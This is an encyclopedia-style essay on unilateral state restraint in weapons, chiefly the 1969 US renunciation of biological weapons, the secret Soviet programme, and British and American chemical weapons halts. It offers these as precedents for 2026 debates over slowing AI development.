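# Unilateral state restraint in weapons and technology as a precedent for AI

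## What unilateral restraint is and how to tell whether it worked

Unilateral restraint is a state's decision to limit its own weapons or technology without first getting a rival to agree to do the same. The United States gave up biological weapons in this way in 1969. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1985 while the United States continued, and South Africa later dismantled a small nuclear arsenal it had secretly built. Governments and scholars disagree about whether rivals usually follow or take advantage.

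Harold Brown, the American Secretary of Defense, told the House Budget Committee in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The line became a slogan for sceptics of unilateral restraint. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021), written for a hawkish American think tank, quotes it with approval and reports almost no evidence that rivals answered American restraint with restraint. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is more hopeful. It argues that a step by one state can still prompt a response or prepare the ground for a treaty, though the response may be late and indirect.

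In 2026 the same dispute reached artificial intelligence. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies urged the American government to back international means of slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explained that everyone may be safer if all slow together, but a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026).

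Most of the historical evidence comes from the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to 1991. The two states built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and each took the other's forces into account when planning its own. From the 1960s on, critics of American weapons programmes described this competition as a loop in which one side's building made the other feel threatened and build too. If they were right, then when one state stopped building, its rival should have stopped too. Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two sides took notice of each other, but they reject the claim that American building drove the race, and with it the hope that American restraint could have ended it.

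### Definition and forms

A state practices unilateral restraint when it limits its own weapons or technology without first bargaining for limits on others, and it accepts the risk that no other state will follow. Under a treaty, each side's limits depend on the other's. The parties bargain before accepting them, and often agree on how to check compliance and how a party may leave.

Bidgood and Revill, writing for UNIDIR, define unilateral initiatives as measures by one state, or a group of states, to reduce or eliminate arsenals "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". The word "necessarily" allows for deadlines and for invitations to reciprocate. In July 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to nuclear tests until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States also refrained. The halt was unilateral because only its extension depended on the United States.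 Their definition covers only arsenals, but restraint in the wider sense also covers civilian technologies and weapons that a state has not yet built.

The forms of restraint differ mainly in how much a state keeps and how easily it can go back. A moratorium is a declared suspension that the state can end at will, and it leaves laboratories, test sites and staff in place. In a production halt, the state makes no new weapons but keeps its existing stock, as Britain and the United States each did for a time with chemical weapons. A force cut takes some troops or weapons out of service and leaves the rest. A state that renounces a weapon goes further and declares, with no end date, that it is giving the weapon up and will not rebuild it. Rollback means ending a nuclear weapons programme, or dismantling finished bombs, and accepting non-nuclear status. Even after rollback the knowledge remains,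 so a country that has built a bomb could build another, given material and time.

Bidgood and Revill list speed as the first advantage of unilateral restraint, since a government can decide and act without waiting for negotiators. Restraint is also flexible, because two states with very different forces can each choose cuts that suit their own, while a treaty would have to find a common measure. Even a step that a government takes purely out of self-interest can improve relations. Bidgood and Revill also list three drawbacks. The rival may not reciprocate, and may dismiss the step as propaganda. The two sides usually have no agreed way to check what each has done. The same flexibility makes the step easy to undo, and a sudden reversal could cause more alarm than the original weapon did.

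### Checking from outside

Verification is how one state checks what another has done. Under a treaty, it can include inspections and exchanges of data. Without a treaty, states rely on what diplomats call national technical means, instruments that a country runs itself from outside the other's territory. Satellites photograph missile silos, airfields and shipyards. Seismometers detect underground nuclear explosions from great distances, though they can miss very small ones.

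These instruments detect some kinds of restraint far better than others. A submarine under construction takes up a dock for years, but a laboratory that grows germs for weapons can look the same from above as one that makes vaccines. A rival could therefore check for itself whether the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in 1985, but not, in the same way, whether the United States had stopped biological weapons work in 1969.

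A state that holds back can try to convince others by voluntarily showing them evidence of its restraint, a practice that Bidgood and Revill call demonstrative verification. The American government publicised the destruction of its biological stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to a converted facility. These efforts may have made little difference to the Soviet military, the audience that mattered most. A Russian institute director said in a later interview that the military would not have believed the Americans whatever proof they offered.

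A state that restrains itself also needs to check whether its rival is taking advantage of the restraint, just as the rival needs to check whether it is real.

### Four outcomes

The rival may match the step. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw many of its shorter-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded on 5 October by announcing Soviet cuts.

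The other state may carry on as before, as the United States did when it conducted more than 20 nuclear tests during the 19 months of Gorbachev's halt to Soviet testing.

A rival may exploit the restraint openly, building faster or further because the other side has stopped. Edward Rowny, an American general and arms negotiator, describes what he took to be a case of this in *Engineer Memoirs*. He recalled that the United States stopped at 1,000 intercontinental missiles and 40 missile submarines, while the Soviet Union went on to 1,600 missiles and 62 submarines.

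Or the rival may exploit the step by professing restraint while secretly working on the weapon. The usual example is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which argues against signing any AI agreement with Beijing, cites the secret work that the Soviet Union began just after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. This example is evidence against treaties without inspections at least as much as against unilateral steps, because the Soviet Union had by then signed the convention itself.

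It is harder to tell whether a rival ignored a step or exploited it than these examples suggest. A rival that ignores restraint does what it would have done anyway, while one that exploits it does more. Rowny's figures fit either description. Soviet planners may have always meant to build 1,600 missiles, or they may have raised their target because the Americans had stopped and they saw a chance to get ahead. Only the Soviet plans could show which is true.

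### Why sequence does not prove cause

The same difficulty arises when restraint seems to have worked. Suppose a state stops making a weapon and its rival stops a year later. The rival may have followed the example, or it may have run out of money, lost interest in the weapon, or completed its planned programme. In 1991 the Soviet government was desperately short of money, and Bidgood and Revill think the prospect of savings may have helped win over senior advisers who opposed reciprocating Bush's cuts. Bush's announcement very probably affected the timing, since Gorbachev replied within days. It is much less clear how many of the Soviet cuts would have come anyway a year or two later.

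A rival's failure to respond does not prove that restraint failed, either. Gorbachev's moratorium ended in February 1987 with no joint halt and no new legal limit on testing. Yet Bidgood and Revill credit it with helping to revive discussion of testing between the Soviet and US governments, which carried out a joint experiment in measuring nuclear tests in 1988 and ratified two older treaties on nuclear explosions in 1990. A moratorium that looked like a failure in 1987 might therefore have been judged a modest success by 1990. But a longer gap allows more time for other causes to contribute, and by 1990 relations between the two countries had improved for many reasons besides the test halt.

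Comparing budgets over many years does not solve the problem. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, who found "only a vaguely discernible correlation" between changes in American and Soviet military spending. Some new American programmes provoked no Soviet reaction, and others provoked an irrelevant one. This is good evidence against the loop, but also against part of the sceptics' case, though Trachtenberg and colleagues do not emphasise this. If Soviet spending hardly responded to American spending, then American restraint did little to encourage a Soviet build-up. Brown's "when we cut, they build" describes a rival that builds whatever America does. Cutting forces may well still be unwise against such a rival, because its growing strength makes any missing weapon matter more.

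The best evidence would be records of what the rival intended before the step and how its leaders argued afterwards. Governments seldom release such records quickly, and some never do. Without them, it helps to ask whether the rival changed course only on the weapon in question or was cutting everything at the time. With so few cases, even careful work leaves much uncertain, and Bidgood and Revill warn that their three cases do not support general conclusions.

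### A rule for weighing a step

A simple inequality can keep the separate questions apart. It is an aid to reading the cases and has no standing in the scholarly literature. Restraint pays if

C + R + D + (p1 − p0)G > L

C is the money the state saves. R is the danger to itself that the state avoids, such as an accident, a theft, or the spread of its methods to others. D is the diplomatic gain. G is what the state gains if the rival also holds back, and L is the security it loses by lacking the capability. The probability that the rival holds back is p1 if the state takes the step and p0 if it does not.

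We subtract p0 because a rival sometimes stops for its own reasons. A state that takes the step gets C, R and D, bears L, and has a chance p1 of gaining G, but it would have had a chance p0 of gaining G if it had done nothing. The step therefore adds only p1 − p0 to its chance of gaining G.

Suppose a state gives up a weapon that its own generals do not much want. This saves 2 units, removes a danger worth 2 and earns 1 unit of goodwill, but loses 3 units of security. The rival will never give up its own version, so p1 and p0 are both zero. The state still gains 2 units overall (5 − 3), so whether the rival followed is the wrong test of whether such a step worked.

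For a weapon that matters, C, R and D might be worth 1 unit each, L 6 and G 10. The state's own gains then offset only half the loss, so restraint is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the rival holding back by more than 0.3. If that chance rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the extra 0.4 is worth 4 units, the total gains come to 7, and restraint is worthwhile. If the rival was already inclined to stop and the chance rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, the extra 0.1 is worth 1 unit, the total gains come to 4, and restraint is a mistake. Either way, the rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back after the step, so an observer who looked only at what happened afterwards could not tell the good decision from the bad one.

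A rival that exploits the restraint can change the sum in two ways. If the rival sees the restraint as an opening, p1 falls below p0 and the middle term turns negative. If it exploits the opening in secret, L grows, because the state goes without the weapon for years after it would have changed its mind had it known. A moratorium limits that loss, since the state can resume once it notices. But a step that is easy to reverse is also less convincing, and Bidgood and Revill advise states that want a response to choose measures that involve sacrifice and are difficult to undo. Measures that make a rival more likely to follow therefore tend to increase the state's loss if the rival does not.

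A state also cannot assume that p1 stays the same from one step to the next. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a state could start a sequence of matched steps by announcing small ones in advance and inviting the rival to answer. It would take larger risks only as the answers came. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted his rules. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler objects, as Bidgood relays in an earlier article, that the method does not ensure a rival who proved trustworthy over small things will remain so when the stakes, and the temptation to cheat, are higher.

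## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, when it was about 25 years old. Biological weapons use living germs, or poisons taken from living things, to kill or sicken people, livestock or crops. Scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland studied the germs, and workers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas grew them in bulk and loaded them into munitions. During the 1960s the military ran large trials on land and at sea, which convinced the Army that it could attack a wide area. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon stopped the programme just when it "had finally reached fruition". But the United States held only a small stock of germs and few means of delivering them, as Bidgood and Revill report, and officials still disagreed about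 what the weapons were for.

### The decision of 1969

The pressure on Nixon was mostly about chemical weapons. American forces in Vietnam were using tear gas and herbicides, which Soviet diplomats called "a crime against humanity". At the United Nations, non-aligned states proposed a resolution interpreting the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using poison gas and germs in war, as covering tear gas and herbicides. At home, the military had caused scandals by testing nerve agent in the open air and dumping old chemical munitions at sea. About 5,000 scientists signed a petition for a full policy review. Politicians and the public tended to treat chemical and biological weapons as one subject, so the dispute over chemical weapons also brought the biological programme under scrutiny.

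On 30 April 1969 the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was "increasingly concerned" about the two programmes and how they looked to the public. On 28 May Kissinger ordered a government-wide review, which took about six months.

Nixon's science advisers, a panel of outside experts, wrote the assessment that most damaged the case for biological weapons. Bidgood and Revill describe it, drawing on a history of the decision by Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan. The advisers accepted that germs could be potent and were fairly cheap to make compared with chemical weapons. But germs lose strength in storage and act slowly, since victims fall ill only after an incubation period. They were also less reliable in the field, and nobody could predict their effects with confidence. The advisers saw little use for them on the battlefield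 and limited value in threatening to retaliate with them. They recommended that the United States stop making and stockpiling the weapons but continue defensive research.

After considerable disagreement, the National Security Council reached much the same view on 18 November. According to its minutes, the military retaliatory value of biological weapons was "not great". An enemy undeterred by thousands of nuclear warheads was unlikely to be deterred by anthrax. The council favoured ending the offensive biological programme but keeping chemical weapons, partly as a deterrent.

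Officials also worried that other countries would copy the weapon. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had advised in 1964 that there were "few obstacles" to a reasonably modern state acquiring some biological or chemical capability. The United States led the world in nuclear weapons, which were expensive and hard to build, so it had little reason to draw attention to a cheap alternative.

Nixon probably gave up biological weapons mainly because they had little military value. Protest explains why the review happened in 1969, but it does not explain the result very well. The protesters objected mainly to the use of chemical agents in Vietnam, and Nixon did not give up tear gas or herbicides. He gave up the weapon his advisers thought he could most easily do without. Tucker found that Nixon treated the question as military and political, with little interest in the ethics. Nixon left the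 decision out of his memoirs.

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all use of biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and confine its research to defence, such as immunisation. He had told the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks. He also backed the principles of a British draft treaty banning the weapons. Kissinger had spoken to the British embassy the day before, but there is no sign that anyone warned the Soviet government in advance.

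The announcement did not make clear whether it covered toxins, which are poisons produced by living organisms, such as the one that causes botulism. Because toxins are not themselves alive, officials could argue that they belonged with chemical weapons. In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins.

### Showing that the programme had stopped

The United States began destroying its stocks in July 1971, some 20 months after the announcement, and finished in 1972. American and foreign journalists watched the destruction. The government converted its laboratories and plants to other work and published more about its research. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three colleagues visited former weapons buildings that were to become cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, so they saw the buildings much as the Army had left them. At a press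 conference afterwards, Petrovsky complained that the visit had been superficial, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

Most of this evidence came too late to affect the Soviet decision about its own programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971. By then the Americans had been destroying stocks for less than six months, and Petrovsky's visit was still eight months away. For most of the time Soviet officials were deciding, they had little more than Nixon's word. Faster destruction might still not have persuaded the Soviet military.

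American openness also seems to have helped Soviet weapons designers, who could draw on the many papers from the old American programme that the United States declassified in the 1970s. One Soviet bomblet, a small munition that a larger bomb scatters, closely resembled an American design in those papers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 2001 the American government moved to reclassify many of the documents, but it could not recall copies that had circulated for decades.

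### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain had suggested in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons first, because they might be easier to ban than chemical ones. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty covering both instead, which would have kept American conduct in Vietnam under discussion.

In August 1970 American diplomats reported signs that the Soviet position was about to change. By the end of March 1971 the Soviet Union had put forward its own draft of a separate biological treaty, which a member of Kissinger's staff called a "substantial shift toward our position". The two governments then did most of the negotiating between themselves and presented identical texts on 5 August 1971. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons,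 and to destroy or convert to peaceful use any they have.

The final text was weaker than the British draft. The two powers dropped a ban on research aimed at weapons. Leitenberg says they also removed provisions for on-site verification, though by other accounts the draft had few of these. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

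Nixon's renunciation very probably helped bring about the treaty. The United States could hardly have promoted a ban while it was still producing biological weapons, and the Soviet position shifted within a year and a half of the announcement. According to the preface to the U.S. Department of State's documentary record of the period, the announcement was meant to prepare for a UN convention and for Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol. The Senate approved neither in Nixon's first term and did not approve the convention until 1974.

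But the British proposal came before the renunciation, and both powers had another motive for finishing the treaty. They were negotiating limits on nuclear missiles, which mattered far more to them, and a quick agreement on biological weapons would help those talks. Nixon was dismissive of the treaty in private. Bidgood and Revill say only that the renunciation helped to build momentum, and the evidence does not support much more than that. The Soviet leaders who approved the treaty also gave up little by agreeing, because they did not plan to obey it.

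### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. In 1971 a top-secret order prioritised modern biotechnology for military purposes and called for a new organisation, Biopreparat. It used the Soviet pharmaceutical industry as civilian cover but reported to a directorate of the military's General Staff. Its scientists were to use genetic engineering, then very new, to make germs deadlier, hardier or harder to treat than any found in nature. All of this offensive work became illegal in 1975, when the convention took effect.

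Biopreparat worked alongside the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across these bodies, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its peak, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). At least seven of the plants were kept ready for wartime, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order. The scientists produced strains of anthrax and tularemia that resisted several drugs. They also altered plague bacteria so that standard tests would miss the infection until it was well advanced.

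In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages outside it, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. They closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The deaths show that making such weapons can endanger a country's own people, a risk the United States no longer ran because it had stopped making them.

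American intelligence on the programme remained poor throughout the 1970s. The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main Soviet institutes, defected to Britain. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow, and the National Security Archive has published a Soviet official's notes of what they said. Over the next 14 months Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed.

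In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the offensive programme had existed and continued until that March. In September Russia promised to let British and American visitors into its military biological sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996. Vladimir Putin's government withdrew Yeltsin's admission, and Russia has since officially maintained that the Soviet work was purely defensive. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016, so nobody outside Russia could be certain that the programme had ended.

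### Why the Soviet programme grew

The Soviet leaders may have expanded their programme because they saw an opportunity when the United States stopped, because they believed it had not stopped, or for reasons of their own that Nixon's decision barely affected. Zilinskas and Leitenberg, who wrote a 900-page history of the programme, could not settle the question because the military archives are closed and the scientists they interviewed had never held the clearance needed to know how the leadership decided.

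The available evidence points mainly to domestic reasons for the Soviet programme. But in August 1967, more than two years before Nixon's announcement, the party leadership and the government issued a secret decree that reviewed the American chemical and biological programme and called for Soviet preparations to match. This is some evidence, though not much, for the arms-race loop that Trachtenberg and colleagues reject, since the American programme did prompt a Soviet order to build. The Soviet Union did not follow when the United States later gave up its biological weapons.

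The order of 1967 seems to have achieved little at first. One Biopreparat scientist recalled that the programme was so unproductive in the late 1960s that commanders considered closing it. Soviet biology was also weak. For decades the state had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and few Soviet microbiologists understood the new molecular methods from the West.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, saw a way to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971, according to Pasechnik, he sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing that the country needed biological weapons based on the new science. Several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had no personal interest in such weapons and wanted the money and influence. People attribute to him, perhaps wrongly, the remark that the committee would never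 pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His main ally in the military was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the germ programme since the 1950s and did not want to lose it.

The General Staff was receptive. Brezhnev left most military questions to the generals, who were keen to acquire any technology the Americans might be developing. They were also worried about China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops along the border in 1969. Many of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named China as the intended target. If they were right, American restraint could have done little to remove the motive for the Soviet programme.

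Either side of this argument could use Nixon's decision. Zilinskas suggests that it may have strengthened the Soviet officers who thought biological weapons useless, because the Americans had now apparently reached the same conclusion. Smirnov, in Zilinskas's reconstruction, would have answered that the Americans were lying and had moved the work into companies and universities. Soviet officers could find support for his view in an American army journal, which in 1970 had run a lead article on "ethnic weapons" that would harm only people with certain inherited traits. In the Soviet Union such an article would usually have meant official approval, and Soviet readers may have assumed that the same was true in America.

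The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still making biological weapons and that they had to keep up, though some scientists found the briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known from raw reports that the American programme was over, but may not have passed this on. The scientists and many officers may therefore have sincerely doubted that the United States had stopped, while a few people at the top knew that it had.

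The argument that the Soviet Union deliberately exploited the American renunciation rests on the value of surprise. An enemy that did not know about a new germ could not prepare a vaccine against it, and an enemy that trusted the treaty was less likely to look. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that "we communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while", and that large military programmes would continue meanwhile. This fits a plan to exploit American restraint, but it fits equally well with a leadership that would have built the weapons anyway and welcomed the cover. Without the Soviet military's records from 1970 and 1971, the second reading is more likely, because the programme's backers had strong reasons to want it whatever the Americans did.

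### The American deception

The United States also gave the Soviet Union reason to doubt its renunciation. Since 1965 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. According to Leitenberg, they continued after Nixon's announcement in November 1969, using a double agent to report that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

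Garthoff's *Polyakov's Run* (2000) traced the false reports to channels that included Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans. *Cassidy's Run* (Penguin Random House, 2000) recounts a parallel operation in which American agents passed secret nerve gas formulas to Soviet spies, which could have spurred Moscow to develop a more powerful gas.

Experts disagree about how much harm the biological deception did, and Leitenberg himself has described it in different ways. In their 2012 history, he and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief and may have led to the great expansion of the anthrax programme. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that he thought it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. These statements are compatible if the false reports influenced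 how much anthrax the Soviet Union made, but not whether it had an illegal programme.

Leitenberg based his view on interviews with former officials and senior scientists, and on Central Committee papers that never mention the American messages. The interviews are the better evidence. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission reveals little about what persuaded Soviet leaders 15 years earlier. The timing of the messages gives his view some support, since they had ended before the leadership approved the expansion. But a false report can influence people long after they receive it, especially if their own intelligence service has reasons to repeat it.

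### What the United States lost

The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale, but this appears to have done little direct military harm to the United States. Soviet forces could spread germs from medium bombers or drop them in bomblets, but they could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, by either method. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that nobody ever completed or tested the germ warhead that some writers have described for the SS-18, a Soviet intercontinental missile. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents for use as weapons, but the stockpile still consisted of older strains without genetic modification.

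The danger to American allies was more serious. Europe, NATO's forces there and China were within range. Soviet planners may have meant to use germs on the survivors of a nuclear war, or to sicken the defenders of ports and airfields and then capture the sites intact. Zilinskas judges that every NATO country would have been badly prepared for such an attack.

An American stock of biological weapons would have done little about this. Protection against germs comes from vaccines, drugs, masks and detectors, and Nixon had kept the research that could supply them. The weapons might have deterred an attack by threatening one in return, but the United States could already make a much larger threat with its nuclear arsenal. The American programme also had not discouraged the Soviet one during the 26 years when both existed. In the inequality set out earlier, L was small even though the rival cheated.

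The larger loss came from American ignorance of the Soviet programme. If the American government had known in 1975 what Biopreparat was doing, it could have spent more on defences against the particular germs involved and confronted Moscow 15 years sooner. Keeping its own weapons would not have revealed the programme. Inspections might have, but the two governments had agreed on a treaty without them.

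## British and American halts to chemical weapons production

Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 but kept the US stock of chemical weapons. He promised only that the United States would not use chemical weapons first, and the Army stopped making them at about the same time. Because the United States had halted production without renouncing the weapons, it could start again without breaking a promise. Britain went further. It abandoned its offensive chemical weapons in 1956, got rid of its stock, and never rebuilt it, although ministers decided in 1963 that it should.

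### Britain's decision of 1956

Britain made more than 40,000 tons of mustard gas, phosgene and tear gas during the Second World War. Afterwards it brought home captured German bombs filled with tabun, a nerve agent. Nerve agents disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles until the victim stops breathing, and they are far deadlier than the older gases. Most of the British stock was obsolete, according to The Independent's *Britain comes clean on nerve gas*, which draws on a declaration the government later made to international inspectors. The stock included half a million artillery shells filled with mustard gas and 71,000 tabun bombs that did not fit British aircraft. A pilot plant at Nancekuke in Cornwall made newer nerve agents from 1953 to 1956, according to Hansard (1990), the parliamentary record, but Britain had no full-scale factory for them.

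In July 1956 a Cabinet committee decided to abandon Britain's offensive chemical weapons capability. Ministers later presented this as an act of disarmament. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, told Parliament that Britain had "unilaterally abandoned chemical weapons in the late 1950s" (Hansard, 1985). But his ministry's private guidelines on which old files to keep secret, quoted in The Independent's *Cabinet defied over chemical warfare*, described the reason as "economic rather than the unilateral enthusiasm for arms control" that governments had since emphasised.

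Nuclear weapons made the saving easier to accept. According to STV News' *Operation Sandcastle*, the Ministry of Defence had concluded in 1954 that the captured tabun had no value in a world with nuclear weapons. Having an ally with a large and growing stock of nerve agents probably mattered to Britain too, though the guidelines mention only cost.

A defence minister told Parliament that Britain sank 17,000 tons of captured munitions in the Atlantic in 1955 and 1956 (Hansard, 1994). Britain had disposed of most of the rest by 1960, but kept about 20 tons of its own nerve agent until 1968. The committee had issued no immediate orders to carry out its decision, and officials who disliked the decision took more than ten years to carry it out. One of the sensitive papers mentioned in the guidelines concerned an agreement to make 200 to 400 tons of nerve agent.

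In 1963 new research, fresh intelligence about Soviet weapons and pressure from NATO led ministers to change their minds and decide that Britain should be able to retaliate in kind. The armed services drew up a requirement for an aircraft spray system, but nobody built it. In its later declaration, the government attributed this to economic pressures and a political reluctance to rearm. The military chiefs kept asking for a nerve agent capability until 1976, when King's history of British policy ends. In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher suggested in private that her government might be "negligent" if it did not acquire chemical weapons, according to The Herald's *Thatcher mooted chemical weapons*, but Britain still did not rearm.

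The Soviet Union did not follow Britain's example, but the British government had kept its lack of a stockpile secret until it leaked in the late 1960s. Ministries then argued over how much damage the leak had done, and some officials evidently preferred to keep the Soviet Union unsure. Britain's decision made sense whatever the Soviet Union did, because it saved money and gave up only weapons it could barely use.

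### The American halt

Nixon's November 1969 statement did not mention production. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1990 guide to the treaty talks, calls the halt that followed "unilateral and informal". *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (Wright, 1990) confirms that the United States made no chemical weapons from 1969 until December 1987. It kept a stock that had reached nearly 40,000 tons, according to the CDC, the American public health agency. When the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1975, it reserved the right to use gas against any enemy that used it first.

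The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted production to resume, gave two accounts of why it had stopped. In 1983, *Deterring Chemical War* said that the Army had wanted to calm public fears about the weapons' environmental hazards, and that safer weapons were in prospect. Three years later, *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal* said that the United States had stopped "in the hope that the Soviet Union would also". The earlier account is more convincing, because the Army had just been through the scandals over open-air testing and dumping at sea, and because no American leader publicly asked Moscow to match the halt. If it is right, the halt began as a pause between two generations of weapons, and people described it as a gesture to the Soviet Union only later.

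### The fight over binary weapons

The new generation was binary. A binary shell carries two chemicals, each less toxic than nerve agent, in separate containers, and they mix to form a nerve agent in flight. Soldiers can store one container elsewhere and insert it just before firing, so the shells are safer to keep and move than ones already filled with nerve agent. The Army had studied the idea since the late 1940s, and in September 1973 it announced plans for production.

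Congress refused to pay for new chemical weapons production in the mid-1970s. In 1981 it paid to renovate buildings at Pine Bluff Arsenal where the Army could make chemical shells, but not for the shells. President Ronald Reagan certified the following year that the weapons were in the national interest, but Congress withheld the money until 1985, so the halt continued against his wishes.

Supporters of the programme said that parts of the old stock had deteriorated and that few modern weapons could deliver the rest. They argued that the Soviet Union had continued production, and that a NATO army unable to retaliate with chemical weapons might turn to nuclear weapons sooner. They also expected the programme to push the Soviet Union into accepting the inspections the United States had proposed in a 1984 draft treaty. The Association of the United States Army, which lobbies for the service,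 argued in *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser* (1986) that the Soviet Union would have little reason to give up its superiority without the programme.

Critics doubted that the need was so urgent. One witness before Congress, whose testimony is in the Meselson Archive, accepted that the Soviet threat was substantial but objected to worst-case claims based on flimsy evidence. The witness also said the existing stock was safe enough that men working in the storage sheds did not routinely wear gas masks.

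When Congress did provide the money in June 1985, it allowed the Army to assemble finished shells only if there was still no treaty banning chemical weapons and the president certified that NATO allies' interests required them. The Army also had to destroy its older lethal weapons by September 1994, a deadline that soon slipped to 1997. NATO endorsed the programme in May 1986, but seven European members said they would not accept chemical weapons on their soil even in a crisis. West Germany seems to have agreed in exchange for Reagan's promise to remove, by 1992, the American chemical weapons already there.

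Reagan sent Congress the final certification on 16 October 1987. He said in his statement (Reagan Library, 1987) that the United States sought a global ban on chemical weapons and needed a modern stockpile until a ban was in place. Production began on 16 December, less than a week after Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed at a summit to negotiate such a ban.

### Soviet production and Novichok

The Soviet Union kept building chemical weapons through both the British and American halts. It began industrial production of sarin, a nerve agent, in 1958 or 1959, soon after Britain had stopped. It added soman, a deadlier nerve agent, in 1967. In 1972, three years into the American halt, it began making its own version of VX, the most toxic American agent, and a single factory on the Volga eventually produced 15,200 tonnes of it. These figures come from *We Were Preparing for an All-Out Chemical War*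 (Fedorov 1995). Lev Fedorov was a Russian chemist and campaigner who never worked on the weapons, but he cites government decrees by date and says he drew on the presidential archive. He is more reliable on what the Soviet Union did than on why, because he attributes nearly everything to the greed of the weapons establishment.

The CIA's *Soviet Chemical Warfare Agent Production Program* (1987) offered another motive. It reported that the Soviet government set aside almost $2 billion in the early 1970s to overcome what it saw as an American lead in chemical and biological weapons. American supporters of binary weapons were soon warning of a large Soviet lead, so both governments apparently thought they were behind.

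Part of the Soviet effort went into a secret programme called Foliant, whose chemists developed a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, between 1973 and 1976. Fedorov (1994) reports in *Chemical Weapons in Russia* that five looked promising and that one of these suited binary weapons. He describes them as more effective than VX, with effects that are almost impossible to treat. The American binary programme may have encouraged this work, but the Army's public announcement of its plans cannot have started it, because one Foliant decree dates from June 1973, three months earlier.

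### From Gorbachev's halt to the convention

The Soviet Union did not admit to having chemical weapons until March 1987. The next month Gorbachev announced in Prague that it had stopped making them. The CIA could not tell whether this was true, because a halt in production was very hard to verify from outside. It believed that the Soviet Union by then needed only a few hundred tons of agent a year, to replace old stock and train troops. Even if the military plants had closed, engineers could have converted any of about 40 pesticide factories within weeks or months, and four of them could have made at least 10,000 tons a year.

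To show that it was sincere, Gorbachev's government invited 110 foreign diplomats, experts and journalists to Shikhany, its main chemical weapons site, in October 1987 and displayed 19 kinds of munition. A Western officer called the display an "archaeological museum", according to NZPA-AFP's *Display of Soviet chemical weapons*. General Anatoly Kuntsevich assured the visitors that the Soviet Union had no other types of agent, but the Politburo had approved showing only standard weapons, so Novichok was missing. In 1991 Kuntsevich shared a Lenin Prize for binary weapons.

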